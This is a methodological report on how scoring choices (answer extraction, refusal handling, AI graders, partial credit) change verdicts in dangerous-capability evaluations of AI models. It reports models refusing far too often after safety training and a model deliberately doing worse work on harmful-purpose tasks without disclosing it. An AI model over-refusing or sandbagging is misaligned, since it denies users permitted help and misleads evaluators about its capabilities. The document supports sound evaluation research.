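Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. The extraction rule finds an answer in 850 replies, and 680 of those answers are right. The evaluator must then decide how to score the other 150 replies.

| Treatment of the 150 missing answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 680 ÷ 1,000 | 68% |
| Credit at chance | (680 + 37.5) ÷ 1,000 | about 72% |
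| Drop from the test | 680 ÷ 850 | 80% |

If the cut-off is 70%, the model scores below it under the first treatment and above it under the other two. If the cut-off is 75%, the model scores above it only when the missing answers are dropped. The true score could be anywhere from 68%, if a person read the 150 replies and found no right answers, to 83%, if every reply contained one.

Let *r* be the share of replies with a readable answer, *a* the accuracy on those replies, and *k* the number of options. Counting missing answers as wrong gives a score of *ra*, crediting them at chance gives *ra* + (1 − *r*)/*k*, and dropping them gives *a*. The largest gap between these scores is *a*(1 − *r*), which is 12 points here. If 1% of the answers were missing, the gap would be less than one point.

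Standard multiple-choice protocols pick an option at random when extraction fails, according to Nowak and colleagues. On average this gives the same score as adding a quarter of a mark for each missing answer, but it adds noise. With 150 missing answers, the random picks would usually move the score by up to a point either way.

Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have answered. Dropping the missing replies assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, and the evidence is against this. In Molfese and colleagues' tests with reasoning, dropping the unreadable 8.2% would raise the average pattern score from 57.6% to about 62.7%, while crediting them at chance would give about 59.7%. Chance credit came closest to the 60.3% from the AI extractor, which could read most of these replies. Jo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the outputs that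 broke off early, where Qwen3-32B was right on only 37% under its best rule, compared with 82% across all of MMLU.

Giving missing answers chance credit won't always produce the most accurate score. If the extraction rule is badly written, a strong model may have answered nearly all of those questions correctly. It is safer to read the replies, or a random sample if there are too many, and to report the number of missing answers beside the score. A score well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions is itself a warning sign.

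### Refusals

A model asked a hazardous question, such as one about a toxin, may refuse to answer even if it knows the answer, or a separate filter may block its reply before it reaches the evaluator. In either case, there is no answer to extract. Ordinary exam questions rarely lead to missing answers of this kind.

Some extraction rules return an answer even when the model refuses. If a model writes "I can't help with that. A biosafety officer could advise you", a rule that takes the last standalone capital from A to D will return A. On a four-option test, about a quarter of such refusals would earn a point. Scoring by letter probabilities has a similar effect, because a model that was about to apologise still gives each letter some small probability, and the rule picks the letter with the largest. Li and colleagues scored WMDP this way, so a model could not refuse a question in their evaluation.

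Whether a refusal should count as wrong depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A refusal should score zero if the evaluation measures how much the finished product helps an ordinary user, since it gives no help. But if the evaluation measures what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, a refusal gives almost no information, and counting it as wrong would mistake a safeguard for a lack of knowledge. This is a particular problem for models with public weights, since users can train them further until they stop refusing.

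Developers can avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. For its worst-case study of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, OpenAI trained the model further, rewarding compliance with unsafe requests until it refused hardly any. Switching off the external filters and explaining in the prompt that the test is authorised takes less work, but the model may still refuse.

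In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose that all 150 missing answers were refusals. A helpful-only version answers those questions and gets 105 of them right, while its other answers stay the same, so it scores 78.5%. Counting the refusals as wrong gave 68%, which is more than ten points too low. Dropping them gave 80%, which is close, but only because the model happened to do nearly as well on the refused questions as on the others. Dropping refusals also changes what the test covers, because a model is most likely to refuse the most sensitive questions, which leaves those that matter least.

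A score of 68% from a helpful-only model supports a very different conclusion about risk than the same score from a model that refused 150 questions. A system card (a developer's published report on a model and its testing) should therefore report which version of the model produced each score, how many questions it refused and how those refusals counted.

Safety training can also lower scores on tests that have nothing to do with weapons. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. One method taught gpt-oss-20b to copy refusals collected in advance. The model then refused far too often, and its accuracy fell below 10% on three general tests, including GPQA-Diamond. Training the model on its own fresh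 replies instead preserved much more of its ability.

Han and colleagues do not say how much of the fall came from refusals. But GPQA-Diamond normally has four options, so a model that had lost its knowledge should still have scored about 25% by guessing. A score below 10% suggests that many replies contained no answer the scoring could credit. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the training had removed the model's scientific knowledge, when the model may simply have stopped giving answers.

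### Tests with an "unsure" option

Some tests let the model say that it does not know. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions that the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, includes an option for having too little information to answer. This makes it possible to report three figures. Coverage is the share of questions that the model chooses to answer, precision is the share of those answers that are right, and accuracy is the share of all questions that it gets right. They are related by a simple formula:

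accuracy = coverage × precision

The verdict can depend on whether a model guesses when it is unsure. If the model in the running example had chosen "unsure" on its 150 missing questions, its coverage would be 85%, its precision 80% and its accuracy 68%. A second model that answers all 1,000 questions and gets 700 right has an accuracy of 70%, so it reaches a cut-off of 70% and the first model does not. But if the first model had guessed on those 150 questions, it would have scored about 72% on average, above both the cut-off and the second model.

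High precision can matter more than high accuracy when the concern is misuse. A beginner can't easily tell good advice from bad, and one wrong step can ruin a long laboratory procedure. A model that answers fewer questions but is usually right when it does may therefore help a beginner more than one that always answers. An evaluator who reports only accuracy would miss this.

An "unsure" option also lets a model refuse without saying so. If it answers 95% of questions on ordinary virology but only 50% on the most hazardous topics, the gap could reflect caution or ignorance. Testing a helpful-only version of the model would help tell which, because a gap caused by caution should mostly disappear.

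### Underperformance without a refusal

A model could also do worse work than it is able to without disclosing it, which is harder to see than a refusal. Suppose an evaluator gives a model two groups of equally difficult coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. The model attempts all of them and completes 53% of those with a harmless purpose and 47% of those with a harmful one.

If the cut-off were 50%, an evaluator who used only the harmful versions of the tasks would conclude that the model scores below the cut-off. If there were enough tasks to rule out noise, the six-point gap would suggest that the model is more capable than its score on the harmful versions indicates.

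No extraction rule can correct for a model that hands in poor work instead of refusing. The work is complete and the grader correctly marks it as poor, so the result looks just like a lack of ability, and there is no refusal to count. Matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose can reveal the gap in performance, but they are hard to write for a skill that has few harmless uses.

The study weakens the assumption that a model which attempts a task is trying its best. It concerned safety research, so it does not show that models hide what they know about weapons. Still, dangerous capability evaluations include many requests that might give a model ethical doubts, and a six-point gap could change the verdict when the margin is small.

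### How much of this applies to frontier models

Most of the error rates in this section come from small open models. Molfese and colleagues left out models above 8 billion parameters because of cost, and assumed that larger models would show similar trends. Jo and colleagues did not test commercial models.

The best evidence on frontier models comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared chat windows with programming interfaces for seven systems from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 families in spring 2026. To extract answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions, they used a series of patterns, with a small AI model as a backup. This pipeline extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies. They then checked 1,280 items from the lowest-scoring runs by hand and agreed with the automatic reading on 98.7% of them. Apart from a random sample on one test, they checked only items that the pipeline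 had marked wrong or unreadable, so the audit would mostly have missed wrong answers marked correct.

If only 0.1% of answers are missing, counting them as wrong instead of dropping them changes a score by at most a tenth of a point. On that evidence, the 90% failure rates and the 53-point spread do not apply to current frontier models under a sensible protocol. Even among open models, very small ones had the highest failure rates on MMLU.

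The same kinds of extraction failure can still occur in dangerous capability evaluations. Qwen3-32B followed its instructions almost perfectly but lost 28 points because the marking program couldn't read the format of its answers. A frontier model could lose points the same way if an older program can't handle its style. A tight token limit can also cut off a strong model's reasoning on hard questions. Wang and colleagues used tests of general knowledge, reasoning and social behaviour, which are unlikely to prompt refusals. On a test about pathogens or toxins, refusals could easily outnumber ordinary extraction failures.

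Checking for these problems takes little time. If the scoring program can't find an answer in 20 of a model's 1,000 replies, one person can read all 20 in under an hour. Reading another 50 that the program marked wrong would show whether it was rejecting correct answers.

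## Human and AI graders of written answers

A grader must judge whether a written answer, such as a page of instructions for a laboratory procedure, is correct, because it can't be checked against a key like a multiple-choice answer. Two competent graders may disagree. Developers still use such tasks. In *LifeSciBench*, OpenAI's benchmark for life science research, specialists wrote each task and a rubric specific to it.

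### From an answer to a pass or fail

As a harmless example, an evaluator might ask how to measure the acidity of a solution with a pH meter. The evaluator can write either a reference answer, which is an example of a good reply, or a rubric. The rubric might have five points: calibrate the meter, rinse the probe, stir the solution, wait for a steady reading and record the temperature. The grader receives the question, the reply, the rubric and instructions, which might cover whether to give credit for a point that the reply only implies.

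Suppose the reply covers rinsing, stirring, waiting and temperature, and adds "make sure the meter is set up properly". A grader who accepts that phrase as calibration gives 100%, and one who does not gives 80%. The evaluator then applies a pass mark, the score that a single answer needs to count as correct. If the pass mark is "at least 80%", the reply passes with either grader. If it is "above 80%", the reply passes only with the generous one. The share of replies that pass becomes the model's score on the test, and the evaluator compares that score with the cut-off. (Some tests have no pass mark and simply average the graders' scores.)

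### RAND's biology autograder

Experts who can grade answers about hazardous biology are scarce and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use an AI model instead, often called an autograder or a judge. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, built one for biology questions and written laboratory protocols. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it to score 11 models, and GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest. Their preliminary checks suggested that the autograder applied the rubrics as well as human experts did, but they said that firm conclusions would need a more rigorous study and that the rubrics still had problems with clarity and the order of steps.

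In a RAND follow-up, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) measured the graders' errors. The biology part of the study used 48 questions, each with its own rubric of 1 to 22 points. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered the questions, and three biologists with doctorates graded the answers. The researchers treated the average of the three grades as correct and calculated how far each grader was from it, as a percentage of the scale.

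| Grader | Whole rubric in one prompt | One rubric point at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| People without expertise | 18.7% | not tested |

The non-experts were three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology. GPT-4.1 had a smaller error than they did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. However, when Dev and colleagues accounted for differences between graders, its lead shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Smaller models did better when they checked one rubric point at a time. More elaborate instructions rarely helped. When software tuned the grading prompt, GPT-4o's error rose from 13.1% to 28.3%.

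It is hard to say whether an error of 12% means a grader is as good as the experts, because that depends on how much the three biologists disagreed with each other. A low average error can also make a grader look better than it is. In another test in the same study, experts graded 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. With automatically tuned instructions, four grading models all had an error of exactly 18.8%, most likely because they gave every log the same grade. A grader can apparently get within 19% of the experts on average without distinguishing good work from bad, if most of the work deserves a similar grade.

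The average error also doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 graded too high or too low. The tested model's overall score would be exactly right if the errors cancelled out, but 12 points off if they all went in the same direction.

### Right order, wrong level

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether an AI grader scored hazardous answers too high or too low. They put 200 open questions about chemistry and biology to 12 commercial models. GPT-4o mini scored each answer that was not a refusal from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more dangerous answers. It gave up to 25 points each for completeness, how easy the answer would be to carry out, availability of the resources, and how far the answer went beyond published sources. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 of the answers without seeing the AI grader's scores or the models' names.

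The experts agreed closely with each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o mini ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but scored them 18.4 points higher on average.

GPT-4o mini also scored conversations in which another AI spent five rounds trying to talk a model into giving hazardous help. A high score here means that the model resisted well, and GPT-4o mini was again too generous, by 23.8 points. Its generosity therefore made the models' answers look more dangerous than the experts thought they were, but made the models' defences look stronger. Knowing that a grader is lenient is not enough to tell whether its errors exaggerate a risk or hide one.

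Jin and colleagues conclude that their grader is suitable for ranking models but not for measuring absolute risk. This is a serious limitation for dangerous capability evaluations, which compare scores with an absolute cut-off. The 12 models' average scores for dangerous answers ranged from 69 to 78 before the researchers recalibrated them to the experts' scale, and from 52 to 56 afterward, in nearly the same order. With a hypothetical cut-off of 60, recalibration would change the verdict for all 12 models.

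The gap was uneven, so subtracting 18 points from every score would not correct for it. It was smaller on the answers that the experts considered most harmful, but on the conversations it was widest where the experts thought the model had behaved least safely.

Some human graders also score higher than others. One of the three experts gave the dangerous answers an average of 36, while the other two gave 44 and 46. With a cut-off of 40, the verdict on those 50 answers would depend on which expert graded them.

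### What the grader has to decide

Replacing one AI grader with another sometimes changes almost nothing. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) has 423 very hard web-search questions, each with one short answer such as a name or a number. The researchers ran eight combinations of model and search tool, which gave 3,384 replies. Each model first graded its own replies against the reference answers. Three models then each regraded all the replies. One of the three, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had also written some of the replies.

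| Grader | Replies marked correct | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the reply | 723 | 21.37% | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 740 | 21.87% | +0.50 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 706 | 20.86% | −0.50 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 696 | 20.57% | −0.80 points |

The largest change was 0.8 points, averaged over eight combinations. A single combination may have changed more, but the graders could differ only slightly.

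In *Not Worth Another Token*, Kolukuluru, Ashok and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write long research reports. Their graders scored each report for clarity, depth, balance, breadth, support and insight. Reports by GPT-4.1 mini averaged 91.5 out of 100 when the same model graded them and 47.7 when GPT-5 mini did. For support, the scores were 91 and 32, respectively.

The choice of grader could reverse a ranking. GPT-5 mini gave its own reports 58.5. If each model had graded its own reports, GPT-4.1 mini would have led by 33 points, but when GPT-5 mini graded both, GPT-4.1 mini trailed by 11. Neither arrangement is neutral, since a grader may favour its own writing. Some evidence of this also comes from hazardous subjects. Jin and colleagues had five other models grade a sample of the dangerous answers. GPT-4o mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of the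 five, but answers from other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points above it.

Kolukuluru and colleagues also scored the reports on key points, which measures whether a report covers specific facts from source documents and avoids contradicting them. This score was 72.24 with one grader and 72.25 with the other, so the length of the reports does not explain why the graders disagreed on questions such as depth. A grader can check whether a report mentions a fact by reading the text, but rating depth requires deciding what counts as deep, and each grading model applies its own standard.

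A rubric can give graders a standard to judge against. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, tested this with treatment advice for 16 invented diabetes patients. Four open models wrote the advice and graded it, once with a rubric written for each patient and once without. The average scores on the seven questions all fell between 74 and 78 without a rubric, but ranged from 27 to 66 with one. Some of the advice came from models that had received reference documents, which should have made it better. The rubric made the score gap between this advice and the rest 1.8 to 5.1 times as wide, depending on the question.

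The graders with a rubric added up marks for separate points, while those without one chose a number directly, so the rubric's content may not explain the whole difference. The rubric also made differences between grading models more visible. Across the whole experiment, switching the grader from Qwen-3.5 to Gemma-4 raised scores by 13 points, about as much as giving the writer the reference documents did. Telling graders to be strict instead of lenient lowered scores by only two points, so asking a generous grader to be strict probably won't correct its scores.

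Although medicine differs from weapons biology, the lesson about rubrics should apply to both. Questions about laboratory protocols rarely have one short correct answer, so evaluators can't reduce every hazardous question to a name or a number. They can ask graders to check specific steps and quantities instead of judging overall quality. A protocol may still get full marks on a checklist if it contains every step but in an order that would fail, which is one of the problems Persaud and colleagues encountered. A rubric can include points about order, but only if its writers think to add them.

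### One value on the boundary

AI graders often return round numbers, so many answers can land exactly on a pass mark. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* how much this can matter, though their example measured emergent misalignment rather than capability. In emergent misalignment, a model that has received further training on a narrow subject starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. GPT-4o mini scored each of the model's answers from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30.

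By that rule, 26.87% of answers from a model trained on legal data were misaligned. When the researchers also counted scores of exactly 30, the rate for the same answers and scores rose to 42.00%, because about 15% of the answers had scored exactly 30.

Gupta and colleagues removed the jump by averaging all the scores the grader might write, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the score it wrote. Suppose the grader gives 20 a probability of 0.3, 30 a probability of 0.5 and 40 a probability of 0.2. Ordinary scoring records 30, so whether the answer counts as misaligned depends on whether the boundary is included. The weighted average is 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 29, which counts as misaligned under either rule. If the probabilities of 20 and 40 were swapped, the average would be 31 and the answer would count as aligned under either rule. With weighted averages, the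 misalignment rate was 32.71% whether or not the boundary was included.

This makes the result stable but not necessarily correct, because the rate still depends on the choice of 30 and on the grader. On another set of answers, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02% under the same boundary rule. The method also needs the grader's probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-5 mini. Without them, an evaluator could run the grader several times on each answer and average the scores.

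Capability tests have the same problem. A five-point rubric allows only six scores, so if the pass mark is 80%, many answers will score exactly that. A pass mark of 70% has the same effect as "at least 80%", but nobody can misread it, because no answer can score exactly 70%.

### How 95% agreement can hide a flip

Evaluators often defend an AI grader by reporting how often it agrees with people. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, experts would accept 480 of them, and the cut-off is 50%. Three AI graders each make 50 mistakes, so each agrees with the experts on 95% of the answers.

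| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Score | Cut-off reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 0 | 48% | No |
| Balanced AI grader | 25 | 25 | 48% | No |
| Lenient AI grader | 50 | 0 | 53% | Yes |
| Strict AI grader | 0 | 50 | 43% | No |

The balanced grader's mistakes cancel out. The lenient grader's mistakes all push the score up, and the verdict flips. In general, if a grader wrongly accepts a share *a* of all the answers and wrongly rejects a share *b*, then:

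measured score = true score + *a* − *b*

agreement = 1 − (*a* + *b*)

Agreement therefore limits how far off the score can be. At 95% agreement, the error is at most five points, so it can't flip the verdict for a model with a margin of ten points. With a margin of two points, 95% agreement doesn't rule out a flip, and the evaluator needs to know *a* and *b* separately.

The web-search questions provide a real example. GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the original grading almost equally often, on 98.85% and 98.79% of replies. GLM-4.7 changed 28 marks from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, while Kimi K2 Thinking changed 34 and 7. Kimi's disagreements were more one-sided, so its grading lowered the measured accuracy more.

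A grader's errors can also cancel out for one model and bias the score of another. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, its errors cancel for a model that gets half its answers right. If a model gets only 10% right, there are far more wrong answers to accept by mistake, and the measured score is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%. For a model that gets 90% right, the measured score is 86%. Dangerous capability evaluations often look for the first signs of a skill that models mostly lack, and in those cases a grader with equal error rates will overstate the model's ability.

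Graders can agree closely even when the test is faulty. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for measuring deception, whose developers reported 97.1% agreement with people. In 27 of the scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed to behave well. One prompt asked the model to hand over a donation certificate but left out that the donation had never happened, a fact included in the grader's notes. Graders who rely on the same flawed notes can agree with each other and still judge the model unfairly. A scientific error in a hazardous-biology rubric would cause the same problem.

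### Panels, human review and calibration sets

Taking the average or majority verdict of several AI graders reduces random error, but not a bias they all share. In the work by Jin and colleagues, the average score from the five other graders was at most about eight points below GPT-4o mini's, while the experts' score was 18 points below it. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but a panel of those five would probably still have scored the dangerous answers around ten points too high. A panel is more useful against favouritism, as long as its members come from different developers.

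Human adjudication means having people settle the cases that matter most, such as answers on which two AI graders disagree or whose scores fall close to the pass mark. Kimi K2 Thinking and the original graders disagreed on 41 of 3,384 replies, so one person could have resolved the whole 0.8-point difference in an afternoon. But adjudicators who see only disagreements will miss any mistake that both graders made, so they should also read a random sample of the answers on which the graders agreed, without seeing the grades.

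A calibration set is a sample of answers that experts have graded as well, which lets the evaluator estimate a grader's errors and correct for them. Let *α* be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and *β* the share of right answers that it rejects. Then:

true score = (measured score − *α*) / (1 − *α* − *β*)

For the grader that reported 14%, this gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90, which is 10%, the correct figure.

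The correction depends on how well the sample represents the answers being graded. RAND's 48 answers all came from Mistral-7B, and a grader that spots a small model's mistakes may miss subtler ones in fluent answers from a frontier model. Error rates can also vary by subject or change when a developer updates the grading model. The safest sample is a random one from the answers of the model under test.

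The sample of regraded answers also has to be large enough for the margin between the score and the cut-off. Suppose a model scores 55% against a cut-off of 50%, and experts regrade 200 of its answers. They find that the AI grader wrongly accepted eight and wrongly rejected two. The best estimate is that the grader raised the score by three points, from a true 52%, but the 95% interval for that shift runs from about zero to six points. The true score could therefore be as low as 49%, which is below the cut-off. With 800 regraded answers and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to between about 1.5 and 4.5 points, and the whole range of corrected scores would be above the cut-off, leaving aside the noise from the choice of questions.

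## All-or-nothing and partial credit

A hard task usually has several parts, and a model can get only some of them right, so the evaluator needs a credit rule to combine the marks for the parts into one mark for the task. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only if every part is right, while per-part credit gives the share of parts that are right. With weighted milestones, some parts earn more than others. If a task has a three-point step and a one-point step, a model that completes only the three-point step scores 75%. Some tasks end in a measurement instead, such as how fast a program runs. The evaluator can report that as a continuous score, or set a pass mark and record only whether the model reached it.

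Suppose a question lists five statements and the model must mark each one true or false. If it has an 85% chance of marking each statement correctly, independently of the others, it averages 85% with credit for each part, but only about 44% (0.85⁵) if it must get all five right to get any credit.

| Per-part score | All-or-nothing, five statements | All-or-nothing, ten statements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 3% | 0.1% |
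| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Real mistakes aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a question tends to get several statements wrong at once. An evaluator therefore needs the individual answers to convert one score into the other. With five statements per question, a per-part score of 85% is compatible with any all-or-nothing score from 25% to 85%. The all-or-nothing score would be 85% if the model got every statement wrong in 15% of the questions and made no other mistakes, and 25% if it got exactly one statement wrong in 75% of the questions.

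### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists wrote the test's 322 questions from their own experience in the lab, and 221 of the questions include an image. The questions can be asked in several formats. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) explains that SecureBio recommends the multiple-response format, in which a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement in a list and none of the incorrect ones.

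Expert virologists averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, both in the multiple-response format and under the same scoring rule. However, each expert answered only a subset of questions chosen to fit their specialities, while o3 answered the whole test. SecureBio therefore also compared them on matching subsets, where o3 beat 94% of the experts. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert SecureBio had tested. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54%.

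The experts scored only 22.1%, in large part because of the all-or-nothing rule. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, the experts would be judging about 74% of statements correctly, compared with about 85% for o3 and 88% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scored per statement, o3 would get about 1.15 times the experts' score instead of double. These figures are illustrations, not rescored results.

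The choice between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit matters when a cut-off is a multiple of a human baseline. Twice the expert score is 44.2% under all-or-nothing scoring, which o3 only just missed, but it would be 148% under per-part credit, which no model could reach. Ho and Berg found a similar problem in the system card for Claude Opus 4. In a trial on acquiring bioweapons, Anthropic put "significant additional risk" at five times a baseline of 25%, but did not state in the card whether a score of 125% was possible.

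Ho and Berg also note that VCT is easier for models in its single-choice and open-answer versions. A developer who compared a single-choice score with the 22.1% expert baseline would therefore overstate the model's capability and the danger it poses. If the model's score instead gave credit for each part, even a random guesser would beat the experts.

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong on 3% of statements, a model that was always right would score 97% with per-part credit but only 86% under all-or-nothing with five statements per question. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key. But key errors can't explain scores near 50%, which would require errors in about 13% of the statements. This supports Ho and Berg in their dispute with Anthropic, which called VCT saturated in its Claude 4 system card because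 models had outscored the experts. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, and Ho and Berg thought it implausible that the remaining half of the test was unanswerable.

### Selecting too much and ruling things out

A multiple-response score also depends on how readily the test-taker selects an option. *Online test administration results in students selecting more responses to multiple-choice-multiple-response items* (2021), a physics education paper, reports that all-or-nothing scores fell substantially when students took the test online on the four items with only one correct option, although the physics was the same. A model that tends to select one more plausible statement would lose marks on VCT in the same way.

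If an evaluator gives per-part credit by counting only the true statements that a model selected, the model can get full marks by selecting everything, so wrong selections have to lower the score.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests several such rules on 31 models, using ordinary science and general-knowledge questions. Under one rule, the model lists the options it thinks are wrong and scores the fraction of wrong options it eliminated, or zero if it eliminated the right answer. On a four-option question, a model that can rule out two options but can't choose between the other two gets two thirds of a mark. Switching to this rule changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. Some of the change probably reflects caution, since Llama 3.1 models tended not to eliminate options. The rule also used a different prompt from the ordinary one, so the rankings being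 compared come from different answers as well as different scoring.

### Milestones in cyber tests

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) provides a cleaner comparison. It contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions in which the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. In one mode, the agent worked alone. In the other, it answered a series of questions that led it through the task, the last of which asked for the flag. The researchers could score these guided runs by the flag alone or by the share of questions answered correctly.

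| Model | Flag, working alone | Flag, guided | Questions answered, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

The two guided columns come from the same runs, so only the credit rule differs. Of these four models, o1-preview comes last on flags and first on questions, while GPT-4o does the reverse. The order on flags is shaky, because each model had one attempt at each task and the gap between 10.0% and 17.5% is only three flags. But o1-preview's own score moves by almost 37 points, which would flip the verdict at any cut-off between 10% and 46.8%. (Comparing the first column with the last would be less fair, since the guiding questions also help the agent.)

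Partial credit usually gives higher scores than all-or-nothing scoring, but not always. In one run, GPT-4o failed to name the file that contained a security flaw, but answered the other four questions correctly and captured the flag. That run scores 1 if only the flag counts, 0.8 with credit for each part, and 0 if every answer has to be right.

These models are old, and current ones get much further. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and became the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps.

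Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps on average, compared with 50% for Opus 4.6, and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which Opus 4.6 never did. The average also hides how uneven Mythos Preview's attempts were. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. Both models would meet a cut-off of half the steps, but only Mythos Preview would meet a cut-off of one complete attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

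Counting steps treats them as equal, which they rarely are. The security company Irregular rates the difficulty of each step in an attack on a roughly exponential scale, usually from 0 to 10. Its paper *Introducing SOLVE+* works through a ten-step scenario based on a known espionage group, in which one data-collection step rates 0.8 and the move to a second computer rates 3.4. Irregular's formula for combining steps raises *e* to each rating, so the term for the harder step is about 13 times as large. An evaluator could use these ratings to weight milestones, but they describe difficulty for people, and a model may get stuck on a step that an expert finds easy.

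Evaluators also have to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Splitting a simple step into three triples its weight in an unweighted count of completed steps, and it is easy to do this by accident.

### Where to put the pass mark on a continuous score

RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that take a human expert about eight hours each. The agent receives a working but mediocre solution and tries to improve it. The raw results come in different units, so RE-Bench rescales them. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1:

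normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

For example, suppose a program takes 60 minutes to run at the start and 10 minutes in the reference solution. An agent that cuts the time to 30 minutes has saved 30 of the 50 minutes that the reference saves, so it scores 0.6. An agent that beats the reference scores above 1.

This number depends on the scale. Someone who cares about proportional speed-ups might use a logarithmic scale, and the same 30-minute program would then score about 0.39. A pass mark in minutes avoids the problem, since the program either meets it or doesn't, whatever the scale.

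To calculate time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) needed to classify each run as a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, they set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. On HCAST, METR's larger set of software tasks, they used the score that the human testers had been trying to reach. If the human average in the program example were 0.64, or 28 minutes, the agent with the 30-minute program would fail, and so would one that had changed nothing.

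The average human score is a fairly demanding pass mark, because many human runs fall below it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that pass-or-fail scoring usually turned partial progress on RE-Bench into zero, since models at the time were below human level on these tasks. When they tried continuous scoring, progress since 2024 still looked faster than the long-run trend. This supports their finding about the trend, but an individual model's verdict could still depend on the pass mark.

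Pass-or-fail scoring now hides differences at the top of the scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses pass-or-fail results from METR's published runs, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 97%, compared with 62% for Opus 4.5 and 45% for Sonnet 4.5. If the runs were free of cheating, a successor to Opus 4.6 could barely raise that rate, even if it beat the human average by a much larger margin. Continuous scores would still show the improvement.

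Partial-credit averages can also be ambiguous because they don't show how scores are spread across tasks. In a SecureBio test, agents rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. If it reached 82% on every tool, it would fail every task at a pass mark of 90%. If it fully matched 80% of the tools and reached only 10% on the rest, it would have the same average but pass 80% of the tasks.

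### One fatal error, or a gap someone can fill

*Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique* (2013), a paper on physics exams, mentions the "deadmouse problem", in which every element of a solution is correct but they are combined in a way that makes the whole unacceptable. Laboratory protocols can fail in the same way, so all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate when an evaluation is about a beginner who follows instructions to the letter or a model acting alone.

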